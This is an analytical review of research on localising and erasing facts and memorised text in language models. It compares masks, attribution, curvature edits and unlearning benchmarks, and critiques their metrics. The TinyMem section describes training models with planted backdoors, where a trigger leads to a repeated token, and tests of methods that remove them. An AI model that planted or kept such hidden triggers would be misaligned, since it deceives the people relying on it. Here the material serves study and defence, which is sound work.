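Judging a selection by its effect on the model can be circular too. Arora and colleagues tested their method on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding circuits, the connected components that carry out a task. Let $d_k$ be the logit margin when the top $k$ components work normally and all others take their activations from the contrasting prompt. The benchmark computes

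$$\frac{d_k-d_0}{d_{\text{all}}-d_0}$$

and averages it over set sizes. The mask method scored 5.6, and the next best entry 1.95. The full model scores exactly 1, so the selected components must favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because the selection leaves out components that work against that answer. Training had pushed the mask to increase this same margin. A high score on new prompts shows that the training succeeded, but the model may normally do the task in another way. Arora and colleagues note that the measure has no upper limit, and they added one based on accuracy, on which their method also did well.

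Attribution and ablation can also contradict each other. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports repeating Dai and colleagues' procedure on 20 prompts, in one layer of a model that reads from left to right. Eight neurons ranked among the top 20 by attribution score on at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. According to the paper, these neurons push the model towards function words and don't store facts. The sample is small, but it shows that removing neurons with high attribution scores doesn't always make the right answer less likely.

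Tests avoid these problems when the correct location is fixed in advance. *MIB* includes one such test for circuits, using a model whose true circuit is known. To run such a test for stored knowledge, researchers have to plant the knowledge in chosen weights themselves.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as a new variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older data, so they couldn't already contain these sentences. For each sentence, the researchers copied the model and fine-tuned only the outgoing weights of a randomly chosen 1% or 0.1% of its feed-forward neurons. They stopped when the average loss fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% per token.

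Each method then selected a fixed share of the neurons in every layer. If $\Gamma$ is the set of injected neurons and $\hat\Gamma$ the selected set, the result is the recall,

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|\Gamma\cap\hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|},$$

or the share of injected neurons that the method found. Selecting 1% of the neurons at random gives an expected recall of 1%.

The study compared Slimming and hard concrete, the two sparse masks described earlier, with integrated gradients and two other methods that score each neuron individually. Zero-Out sets one neuron at a time to zero and measures the effect. Activations scores neurons from their activations in only a single run of the model.

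In Pythia-6.9B, with 1% of neurons injected and 1% selected, recall was 39.9% for Slimming, 36.8% for hard concrete and 12.8% for integrated gradients. The two masks' recall was about three times that of integrated gradients and nearly 40 times chance, but they still missed about 60% of the injected neurons. Across all models and set sizes, the masks' advantage over integrated gradients was statistically significant in 47 of 48 comparisons. Choosing a different random set of neurons for each sentence barely changed the results in GPT-2 small.

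The selection rule explains little of the shortfall in Pythia. The injected neurons fell at random across layers, so some layers had more than 1%, but a perfect ranking would still have found about 97% of them. The rule matters more in GPT-2 small with 0.1% injected. Layers there average only about three injected neurons, and some have five or six while others have none, so a perfect ranking would find about 78%. Slimming found 59% in a later run with 328 sentences.

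Chang and colleagues also tried ranking all neurons in one list. This generally lowered recall, because every method gave its highest scores to neurons in the bottom layers and selected very few from the upper layers. The benchmark counts these bottom-layer neurons as errors unless the injection changed them, even if the model can't produce the sentence without them. Comparing the target with a retain set could have lowered their rank, but none of the five methods did this.

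Some injected neurons may also not contribute to the sentence. Fine-tuning could leave them nearly unchanged, and a method that correctly ignored them would lose recall. Chang and colleagues used the 0.1% setting partly for this reason, since all the injected neurons are more likely to be needed when there are fewer of them. Every method did have higher recall at that setting, even though chance recall was ten times lower.

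### Removing neurons one at a time

Zero-Out measures exactly what a Taylor score estimates, so its result is the most informative one for importance scores. In GPT-2 XL, with 1% of neurons injected, Zero-Out had a recall of 4.1%, compared with 29.7% for hard concrete. A more accurate Taylor expansion wouldn't help, because a perfect one would produce the same ranking as Zero-Out.

The gap depends on how many neurons store the sentence. The table gives recall when each method ranks all the model's neurons together and selects as many as the researchers injected the sentence into. The neuron counts follow from the models' sizes.

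| Model | Injected neurons | Zero-Out | Integrated gradients | Slimming | Hard concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 62.7% | 51.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 307 | 14.7% | 2.5% | 18.1% | 49.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 328 | 16.4% | 12.6% | 45.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-2 small | 369 | 24.0% | 10.3% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 3,072 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 21.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3,277 | 10.1% | 6.1% | 33.6% | 33.3% |

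Zero-Out did better than hard concrete with 37 injected neurons, but with a few hundred or a few thousand, its recall was at most about half of hard concrete's.

For example, suppose that removing all 3,072 injected neurons would raise the loss on the sentence by 6. That averages about 0.002 per neuron, and removing only one would raise the loss by even less, because the loss is almost flat while the model is nearly certain of each word. A neuron that helps with all text would rank above every injected neuron if removing it raised the loss by 0.01. Mask training closes many gates together, so the model becomes less certain of the sentence, the loss gets steeper, and the injected neurons get larger gradients.

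This should be harder with individual weights, since a single neuron in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 outgoing weights. But Chang and colleagues tested no Hessian or Fisher score, with or without a retain set, so the results don't rule out every importance score. The errors in a Taylor estimate might happen to help, and so might a comparison with a retain set. If a fact depends on only about four neurons, the number Dai and colleagues' method selected, removing them one at a time may also work well, unless the remaining neurons compensate for the one removed.

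Zero-Out is also too slow to be practical. Scoring the neurons of Pythia-6.9B for a single text took 8.5 hours on one graphics processor, so 500 texts would take almost six months. Integrated gradients took 43 minutes, hard concrete one minute, Slimming 12 seconds and Activations 0.3 seconds. The masks train quickly here because they have one gate per neuron and use one short text.

### Deleting text the model already knows

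Planted sentences may not resemble what a model learns in ordinary training, so Chang and colleagues built a second benchmark from texts the models had already memorised. It has about 500 texts for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, Bible verses, company addresses and Trump quotes. Nobody knows where these texts are stored, so the benchmark zeroes the selected neurons and measures how much of the text the model loses. Accuracy is the share of the continuation's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given all the correct preceding tokens.

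For Pythia-6.9B, which started at 99.7%, accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Method | Target text, 0.1% removed | Other memorised texts, 0.1% removed | Target text, 0.5% removed | Other memorised texts, 0.5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | −29.2 | −3.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −24.1 | −4.2 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −16.9 | −2.3 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
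| Activations | −11.5 | −2.5 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At the same set size, hard concrete erased much more of the target than integrated gradients did, but it also did more damage to other texts. It is fairer to compare how selective the methods are at a similar loss on the target. Hard concrete's top 0.1% of neurons had almost the same effects on the target and on other texts as integrated gradients' top 0.5%. In Pythia-2.8B, the same comparison favours integrated gradients. For about the same loss on the target, it lowered accuracy on other texts by 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 for hard concrete.

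On this benchmark, Zero-Out came much closer to the masks in GPT-2 XL. Removing its top 0.5% of neurons lowered accuracy on the target by 46.1 points, compared with 57.1 for hard concrete, and both lowered accuracy on other texts by 4.8 points. The comparison is partly circular, because Zero-Out chooses neurons by zeroing them and the benchmark tests them the same way. In Pythia-2.8B, Zero-Out was again well behind, at 25.9 points against 53.2.

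When Chang and colleagues removed the neurons that hard concrete had selected for one address, GPT-2 XL often lost other addresses as well. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible also affected one another, and the order of the zodiac signs shared neurons with the order of the planets. The method may be imprecise, or the model may really use the same neurons for related texts. Ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, and the injection benchmark can't either, because each of its models has only one planted sentence.

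A further experiment tested whether a memorised text is stored in one layer. Removing 0.1% of the neurons in each of GPT-2 XL's upper 47 layers erased more of the text than removing the same total number from any single layer except the bottom one, which all the texts depend on. When the neurons were chosen with Zero-Out or Activations, removing five times as many from one layer still erased less than spreading the removal across layers, except in the bottom layers. So a search confined to one layer would probably miss much of what the model uses to reproduce a text.

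### Personal data in known weights

LACUNA tests unlearning at the level of single weights. Boglioni and colleagues continued the training of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on a mix of ordinary text and profiles of invented people. They divided the profiles into groups and gave each group $g$ its own mask $M_g$, a random 5% of the model's weights that no other group could use. When a profile from group $g$ came up in training, only those weights could change. Leaving out the optimiser's details, the update was

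$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(M_g\odot\nabla L),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The masks had to be this large because with only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the data well enough to be usable. Masks made of whole neurons and attention heads worked about as well as scattered weights, but the researchers chose scattered weights because they require no assumptions about the model's design. Each mask covers about 50 million weights in the smaller model and holds the data for a group of people, so LACUNA can't test whether a method finds the weights for one person's email address.

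Boglioni and colleagues then tried to erase one type of data while keeping another, for example email addresses but not driver's licence numbers. They tested these methods:

- SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation, may change every weight.
- AlphaEdit changes the outgoing feed-forward matrices of five fixed layers and tries to protect other facts.
- MemFlex compares gradients on the target and retain sets to choose which parts of the model may change.
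- OracleGrad knows the true mask. It erases with GradDiff and changes only the weights in the mask.

To measure precision, the researchers gave every weight a score $s$ for how the erasure had changed it. They tried several scores, such as the size of the change or how far it reversed the change from planting, and reported whichever favoured the method most. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals

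$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{in}}>s_{\text{out}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{in}}=s_{\text{out}})$$

for a random weight inside the mask and a random weight outside it. It is 1 if every weight inside scores higher than every weight outside, and 0.5 for random changes.

These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The middle columns give the share of tokens the model still reproduces correctly.

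| Method | Target data | Retained data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

SimNPO erased most of the target data and kept the rest, but it changed the weights inside and outside the mask almost equally. The AUCs were nearly the same for the other data types and for the larger model. Good results on the model's answers therefore don't show that a method changed the weights where the data was planted.

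In the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the edited models on other people's data to see whether the erased data would come back. They then prompted the models 200 times for each of 100 erased profiles and counted a profile as leaked if its data appeared even once. For email addresses, models edited with OracleGrad leaked the fewest profiles, while those edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO prevented leaks as well as OracleGrad did, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. OracleGrad also damaged general ability much less. In the larger model, it lowered scores on the MMLU exam questions by at most 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered them by 25 to 31 points, depending on the data type.

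This is encouraging for localisation, but OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its loss and settings as well as in which weights it updates. Running the same loss on a random 5% of the weights would have shown how much of the benefit came from the true location and how much from leaving the other 95% unchanged.

### What the AUC can and can't show

The AUC in LACUNA measures which weights an update changed, and these are not always the weights where a method located the knowledge. SimNPO doesn't try to locate knowledge, and it can make an email address unlikely by changing weights anywhere between the stored data and the output. MemFlex and AlphaEdit do choose locations, but only whole parts of the model. A random mask covers about 5% of every large matrix, so no large matrix is a better choice than another, and these methods could beat chance only through differences between weights within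 a matrix. Boglioni and colleagues also measured the AUC within the edited parts and found no improvement.

OracleGrad changes no weight outside the mask. When weights are scored by the size of their change, its AUC should therefore be 1 if it changes every weight inside. Its AUC of 0.915 would result if 17% of the masked weights stayed exactly the same, because each of those ties with every weight outside.

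An AUC is also hard to compare with a recall. Suppose the scores inside and outside the mask follow bell curves with the same spread, and the mask covers 5% of the weights. An AUC of 0.915 then means that about half of the 5% of weights with the highest scores are in the mask. With an AUC of 0.515, only 5.6% of them are, barely above the 5% expected by chance. If the mask covered only 0.1% of the weights, an AUC of 0.915 would mean that just 12% of the top 0.1% were in the mask. Boglioni and colleagues chose the AUC partly because it doesn't depend on the size of the mask, but for the same reason it can be high even when most of the selected weights are wrong.

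LACUNA tested no learned masks or Hessian-based scores, so it does not show which of the two families is better at finding individual weights. Either would be easy to add, because the AUC can be computed from a ranking of the weights, without erasing anything.

A method that does well on planted data may not do as well on facts learned in ordinary training. Models may store those facts in particular layers, or in neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights developed together, and a good method could use such patterns. LACUNA's scattered masks contain none, which may make its test harder than finding ordinary facts. However, the planted data entered the model late, through weights set aside for it, and this may make the test easier.

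### Later results on the same testbed

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, September 2026) compared more ways of choosing weights on LACUNA's larger model, including WAGLE, MemFlex and FILA, which is based on Fisher information. Each method chose the same number of feed-forward neurons, and erasure could change only their outgoing weights. The score was the amount of forgetting minus the damage to other abilities.

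With GradDiff and birth cities left out, average scores ranged from 99.5 to 106.6. WAGLE scored 101.4, MemFlex 102.2 and FILA 103.0. Qian and colleagues' own method predicts the effect of the actual erasure step and may later revise its choice of weights. It beat the best competitor, Projected Causal, by 0.01 points, but trailed it by 0.86 with new random seeds. When they included birth cities, Projected Causal led by 7.1 points.

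These differences can't show which method came closest to the planted data. The masks spread the data evenly across neurons, so a neuron with 4,000 outgoing weights will have about 200 of them in the mask, give or take 14. Every neuron is therefore an almost equally correct choice, and the differences must have other causes, such as how much damage it does to change the neurons each method chose.

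Qian and colleagues also planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in small added LoRA matrices. Their score for telling which of the two held a fact had an AUC of 0.981. This AUC measures how well the score sorts facts between two places, which is far easier than finding a few thousand neurons. They then erased 36 facts by changing one place or the other. Changing the place that stored the fact worked better in only 17 cases.

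The match rate is close to chance because changing the LoRA matrices worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever the fact was stored. The AUC is 318/324, which is consistent with 18 facts in each place, since 18 × 18 = 324. With that split, 35 wins for LoRA allow only 17 or 19 matches, even if the stored location has no influence. The experiment is good evidence that the easiest place to erase a fact can differ from the place that stores it. It is weaker evidence about choosing among a model's own weights, because one of the two options was a separate set of matrices that happened to suit the erasure method.

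## Removing memorised text with curvature and with masks

LACUNA and the injection benchmark left out Hessian-based scores, so neither shows how curvature compares with a learned mask. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) makes that comparison on sequences that models had memorised word for word, but only with very small models, because its second-order score needs too much memory for large ones.

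### TinyMem and BalancedSubnet

Sakarvadia and colleagues built a collection of models called TinyMem for these tests. The models follow the design of GPT-2 and have between 418,000 and 9.6 million weights. Some continue number sequences, such as repeated multiplication by 7, and others continue Wikipedia text. Before training, they altered a small part of the data in one of two ways. Noise moves random tokens up or down by one, and a backdoor replaces everything after a trigger with a single repeated token. A model has to learn noise one sequence at a time, but a backdoor is a rule that also works on new sequences. A model has memorised an altered sequence if it reproduces 50 tokens of it exactly.

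The researchers compared 17 methods. Three change how the model trains, three fine-tune it afterwards, and eleven delete weights or neurons, including the five that Chang and colleagues had tested. The second-order method, SOU, computes the same score as Optimal Brain Surgeon but replaces the Hessian with an empirical Fisher matrix $\hat F$ for the memorised sequences alone. It then deletes the weights with the highest scores, whereas Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes those with the lowest.

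BalancedSubnet, the best of the mask methods, gives every weight a trainable score that starts at a random value. At each step it removes the $K$ weights with the largest scores, ignoring their sign, and runs the remaining model on a mixture of memorised and ordinary sequences. The loss is

$$w\,L_R-(1-w)\,L_T,$$

where $L_T$ is the loss on the memorised sequences, $L_R$ is the loss on the ordinary ones, and $w$ is between 0.5 and 0.9. Training changes only the scores, using a straight-through estimator. At the end, the method deletes the $K$ weights with the largest scores for good. Because $K$ is fixed in advance, the method needs no sparsity penalty. A simpler version, Subnet, only raises $L_T$ and has no retain set.

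The table shows results for four-layer models. Each cell gives the share of altered sequences the model still reproduces, followed by its accuracy on ordinary number sequences or its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text.

| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Wikipedia, noise | Wikipedia, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% / 97.0% | 99.5% / 97.0% | 13.1% / 56.9 | 100% / 63.2 |
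| SOU | 0.8% / 87.0% | 49.1% / 76.1% | 1.3% / 58.9 | 100% / 63.1 |
| Subnet | 0.8% / 92.8% | 1.1% / 61.6% | 0% / 60.4 | 96.8% / 109.8 |
| Hard concrete | 9.1% / 94.7% | 0.2% / 96.9% | 0% / 69.9 | 100% / 63.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1% / 96.1% | 0% / 96.8% | 0% / 57.2 | 0% / 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning on unaltered data | 0% / 97.0% | 5.2% / 97.0% | 0% / 51.7 | 0% / 57.6 |

The fairest comparison is between SOU and Subnet, since neither uses a retain set, and neither gives clearly better results. Subnet preserved more accuracy on the noisy number sequences. It also removed far more of the number backdoors, but did more damage to everything else. Subnet is much faster, taking less than a second, while SOU takes 5 to 16 minutes.

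Most of BalancedSubnet's lead therefore seems to come from its retain set, but a retain set isn't enough by itself. Greedy, an older method that deletes weights one at a time, uses gradients from both kinds of sequence but left 98.6% of the number backdoors in place. BalancedSubnet also had a tuning advantage, because Sakarvadia and colleagues tried up to 72 combinations of settings for it and six for SOU.

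The flat loss on well-memorised text may also weaken SOU. When the gradients are tiny, $\hat F$ consists almost entirely of the constant that stabilises its inverse. The score is then proportional to $\theta_i^2$, so SOU deletes the largest weights. This would fit its poor results on backdoors, which the models reproduced almost every time.

Fine-tuning on unaltered data gave better results than BalancedSubnet in three of the four settings, without locating the weights that store the memorised text. For the Wikipedia models, fine-tuning took about an hour, compared with 93 seconds and 15 minutes for BalancedSubnet.

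### Larger models

For a test on larger models, Sakarvadia and colleagues used the 505 memorised texts that Chang and colleagues had published for each of two Pythia models. They counted a text as memorised if the model reproduced its last 40 tokens exactly when given the first 32. SOU, integrated gradients and Zero-Out were too slow or needed too much memory on these models.

| Method | Memorised, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Memorised, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B | Time, 6.9B |
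|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 | – |
| Slimming | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 | 6 s |
| Hard concrete | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 | 58 s |
| Activations | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 | 21 s |
| Greedy | 4.4% | 32.4 | 1.4% | 34.6 | 10 hours |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 | 7 min |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 | 4 min |

BalancedSubnet again gave the best balance between removing memorised text and keeping perplexity low. Every other method that removed most of the memorised text raised perplexity by about 6 or more. The four-minute figure is for one run, and 72 such runs would take 4.7 hours.

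On the Pythia models, Subnet and BalancedSubnet deleted about 2% to 10% of the weights, while most of the other weight-based methods deleted less than 0.01%. Even 2% of the larger model is 138 million weights, or about 270,000 for each short text. Sakarvadia and colleagues take the other methods' worse results as a sign that those methods failed to find the right weights. But the size of the masks is also a reason to doubt that BalancedSubnet found only the weights that store the texts. Another reason is that one wrong token out of 40 is enough to break an exact match.

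### Directions ordered by curvature

BalancedSubnet needs examples of the text it should remove. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to suppress memorised text without such examples. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through OLMo-2 7B. For each feed-forward weight matrix $W$, they built K-FAC's two matrices, $A$ from the inputs and $G$ from the gradients at the output. They computed these gradients using target tokens taken from the model's own predictions.

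The next step uses eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with stretching factors (eigenvalues) $\mu_j$, and let $u_i$ be those of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The weight matrix is then a sum,

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j.$$

Each term is a matrix the same size as $W$ that takes the component of its input along $v_j$ and gives an output along $u_i$. K-FAC estimates the curvature of the average loss in this direction as $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps directions in order of decreasing curvature until they account for at least 60% of the total, and sets $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest. For example, if both matrices had eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the four curvatures would be 16, 4, 4 and 1. The first is 64% of the total, so the edit would remove the other three directions.

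Within one matrix, these directions eliminate the cross terms that make a diagonal score inaccurate. Under K-FAC's approximation, removing a direction raises the average loss by $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_jC_{ij}^2$, and the effects of several removals add up. However, Merullo and colleagues rank directions by $\lambda_i\mu_j$ and ignore the size of $C_{ij}$. Their method also doesn't produce a list of weights, because each direction generally involves every weight in the matrix, so removing some directions changes nearly every weight a little.

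### Why memorised text should be in the flat directions

Importance scores select weights with high curvature, while this edit locates memorised text where curvature is lowest. The two methods are compatible because they use the curvature of different losses. High curvature of the target's own loss means that a direction matters to the target, and the same direction can have low curvature in the average loss because few inputs use it.

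Suppose we average curvature over 10,000 texts. One direction serves a single memorised text and has a curvature of 100 on that text and zero on the rest, so its average is 0.01. Another direction serves ordinary grammar and has a curvature of 1 on every text, so its average is 1. On the memorised text, the first direction is 100 times as sharp as the grammar direction, but its average curvature is only a hundredth as large. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature*, published by the company where the researchers work, similarly explains that changing weights that many examples use has a much larger effect on the overall loss.

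Averaging can dilute the Fisher information along the sharp directions of individual texts, as in this example. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel in the average, but Fisher information is never negative, so it can't cancel. Average curvature is also low because the loss on well-memorised text is flat, so such a text adds little to the average even in the direction that stores it.

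The activations support the explanation, but the difference is one of degree, as memorised and other text evidently each use both flat and high-curvature directions. At the feed-forward input of layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the top 10% of directions by curvature 26% more strongly than memorised text did.

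### Seen and unseen text

To compare the edit with BalancedSubnet, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages that OLMo-2 7B had memorised from its training corpus. They trained BalancedSubnet and chose settings for both methods on half of the passages, then tested on the other half. A second test used 512 historical quotations, a kind of text absent from BalancedSubnet's training. They also tried an edit that uses no data. It splits a weight matrix into pieces by singular value decomposition (SVD) and drops the smallest. The table gives the share of texts that the model still completed exactly.

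| Edit | Passages, 7B | Quotations, 7B | Perplexity, 7B | Passages, 1B | Quotations, 1B | Perplexity, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

The mask and the K-FAC edit did about equally well on new passages from the same corpus, but K-FAC removed far more on quotations. A developer who wants a model to stop reciting anything would prefer K-FAC, but one who has to erase a single novel would want the Gettysburg Address to survive, which makes the mask's 60% the better result. An appendix to the paper describes the quotations as a check that knowledge outside the target survives. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) says explicitly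 that the edits it studies can't make the fine-grained deletions that unlearning requires.

The SVD results also make it less clear that curvature is responsible for the effect. In the larger model, SVD did slightly better than K-FAC on the passages and on perplexity and slightly worse on the quotations, so much of the effect may come from simplifying a weight matrix in almost any sensible way. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the smaller model. K-FAC still required some memorised text, because Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by testing how well each choice worked, and settled on layers 23 to 25 of 32.

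Given the start of a memorised passage, the model edited with BalancedSubnet's mask often repeated the word "measure" over and over, probably because nothing limits how far training can raise the loss on the memorised text. The model edited with K-FAC usually produced a plausible alternative. But on ordinary text, BalancedSubnet changed the model's ranking of likely next words less than K-FAC did.

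Neither method removed the text completely. When Merullo and colleagues varied the position of the prompts, the average length of text they could extract word for word rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the K-FAC edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. They do not claim full removal, and they expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

### Damage to arithmetic and rare facts

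The K-FAC edit also impaired abilities that nobody had asked it to remove. These are accuracies for the 7B model:

| Test | Before | BalancedSubnet | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA, with a relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| PopQA, factual questions from memory | 80.7% | 77.9% | 59.8% |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 67.5% | 61.0% | 44.7% |
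| BIG-Bench Hard, mostly reasoning | 49.9% | 46.3% | 47.5% |

After the edit, the model could still find an answer in a given text, but it was worse at recalling one from memory. In one arithmetic problem, its reasoning was exactly the same as before the edit, but it then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on true-or-false logic puzzles rose from 76% to 81%.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% of its original value on companies' chief executives, but changed by only a few points on countries' largest cities. The researchers ranked these kinds of fact by a rough proxy for frequency, taken from an earlier model with different training data, so the trend is more reliable than the exact order. Dilution should produce this trend, because a fact that appears in one text in a million adds almost nothing to the average curvature, whether or not the model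 has memorised a particular sentence about it.

Arithmetic is harder to explain, because it comes up often. Merullo and colleagues suggest that either the model has memorised individual sums or exact calculation depends on narrow directions that few other tasks use, but they can't tell which.

Editing could also erase rare facts. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine edits to directions in which the loss on general abilities has low curvature, so that adding new facts does little harm elsewhere. If rare facts depend on the same directions, an edit could overwrite them without visibly changing that loss.

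### Natural stories and random strings

Text that resembles nothing else should be the easiest to remove. Merullo and colleagues' cleanest result came from an image classifier that had memorised random labels for 10% of its training images. Their edit cut its recall of these labels from 82% to 3.5%. The classifier then labelled two-thirds of those images correctly, though it had never seen their correct labels in training, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%.

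Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested whether the same holds for language. They trained models of about 344 million weights on 20,000 short children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They used hard concrete and integrated gradients to find the neurons responsible for the memorisation, and removed them.

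Both methods only partly removed the memorised text, and both damaged the model more when that text was natural stories rather than random strings. The difference was largest for integrated gradients, which removed the random strings very effectively but the stories poorly. Loss on the repeated stories and on new stories fell together during training, so there was no separate phase in which the model only memorised.

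Neither method's objective included a retain term, although Ghosal and colleagues chose hard concrete's settings to limit damage on other stories. Both methods also selected whole neurons. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a weight mask like BalancedSubnet's would fail on natural stories.

The target loss may be part of the difficulty. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) measured each token's advantage, meaning how much more probable it was under a model than under a reference model that had seen less of the text. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total advantage. In a sentence that gives someone's phone number, for example, the digits have a larger advantage than the word "is". A loss averaged over every token in a story therefore also points to weights the model needs for any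 story. The paper's method corrects activations at suspicious positions as the model writes, so it doesn't need to identify which weights to change.

### The entanglement theorem

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that training tends to store natural text in shared directions. The proof covers a network of two linear layers, $f(x)=W_2W_1x$, trained on squared error in infinitely small steps from a particular starting point. An earlier theorem shows that this training ends at the smallest-norm solution, the product $W=W_2W_1$ whose squared entries have the smallest sum among all those that fit the data exactly.

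The proof divides the input into shared features and private features, and assumes that the memorised text has a private feature $n$, of length 1, that doesn't overlap with any other text's. Let $W^*$ be the solution without the memorised text, which by assumption uses only shared features, and let $\Delta$ be the correction needed to memorise that text. Storing the correction separately gives

$$W=W^*+\Delta n^\top,\qquad \|W\|^2=\|W^*\|^2+\|\Delta\|^2.$$

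One could then remove it without affecting any other text. The entangled solution instead spreads the correction over the $k$ directions that $W^*$ already uses and one new one. Spreading reduces the sum of squares. For example, one change of 1 adds 1, while four changes of 0.25 add a total of 0.25. Ghosal and colleagues also assume that $\Delta$ is longer than 1 and at right angles to the outputs of $W^*$, and that $W^*$ is small. They then bound the squared norm of the entangled solution by $\|W^*\|^2+2\|\Delta\|^2/k$. When $k$ is above 2, this bound is less than the separate solution's squared norm, so training can't end at the separate solution.

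The argument compares the sizes of the two solutions without showing that the entangled one exists, and in this setting that solution seems not to exist. A smallest-norm $W^*$ uses only directions that are combinations of the ordinary inputs. Any change to $W$ along those directions alters the output for at least one ordinary input, so the network no longer fits the ordinary data exactly. The experiment with the stories is therefore better evidence for entanglement, since it doesn't depend on the theorem.

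### Isolating memorised text during training

If memorised text is hard to separate after training, one could keep it separate from the start. Ghosal and colleagues first tried letting repeated stories update only certain neurons and all other stories update only the rest. The model learned worse overall, and removing the memorisation neurons damaged it more as training went on, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence. This result matters for tests like LACUNA, which also confine updates to chosen weights, because knowing where the updates went doesn't guarantee that one can remove those weights without damaging the rest of the model.

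In their alternative, MemSinks, every text updates 70% of the feed-forward neurons. The other 30% form a pool, and each text activates its own fixed 30% of that pool whenever it appears. Training on other texts erodes what the shared neurons have memorised, but it disturbs a text's own pool neurons less often. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found similar interference in Pythia models, where other training data made the models forget texts they had begun to memorise. This explains why the models need many repetitions to memorise such texts.

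On the children's stories, MemSinks matched ordinary training on new text. Without the pool, its loss on the repeated stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them, so some memorisation remained. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' tests, an earlier method of this kind removed the noise but cut accuracy on number sequences from 97% to 42%.

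MemSinks has to recognise each repetition of a text. It still worked with errors in 10% of the labels, but much less well with errors in 50%. Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested it against deliberate attempts to extract the text, and it can't help with a model that is already trained.

### From memorised text to facts

Suppressing a text can leave its facts in place. After the K-FAC edit, OLMo-2 7B no longer continued the first sentence of *Harry Potter* correctly, but it still put the Dursleys in Privet Drive and completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The edit therefore succeeded on the *Harry Potter* sentence as measured by exact match, but it would not be enough for someone trying to erase the Dursleys' address.

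Average curvature can't single out one fact, because it reflects how much the model's inputs use a direction, not what the direction contains. A well-known fact such as Ireland's capital should lie closer to the directions that many inputs share, where removal does wide damage, while a private person's address should lie in the flat directions, among thousands of other rare facts. Finding the address there would also require the curvature of the loss on that address. The ratio of the two curvatures would adapt Foster and colleagues' score to rank directions instead of weights, but Merullo and colleagues did not test this ratio.

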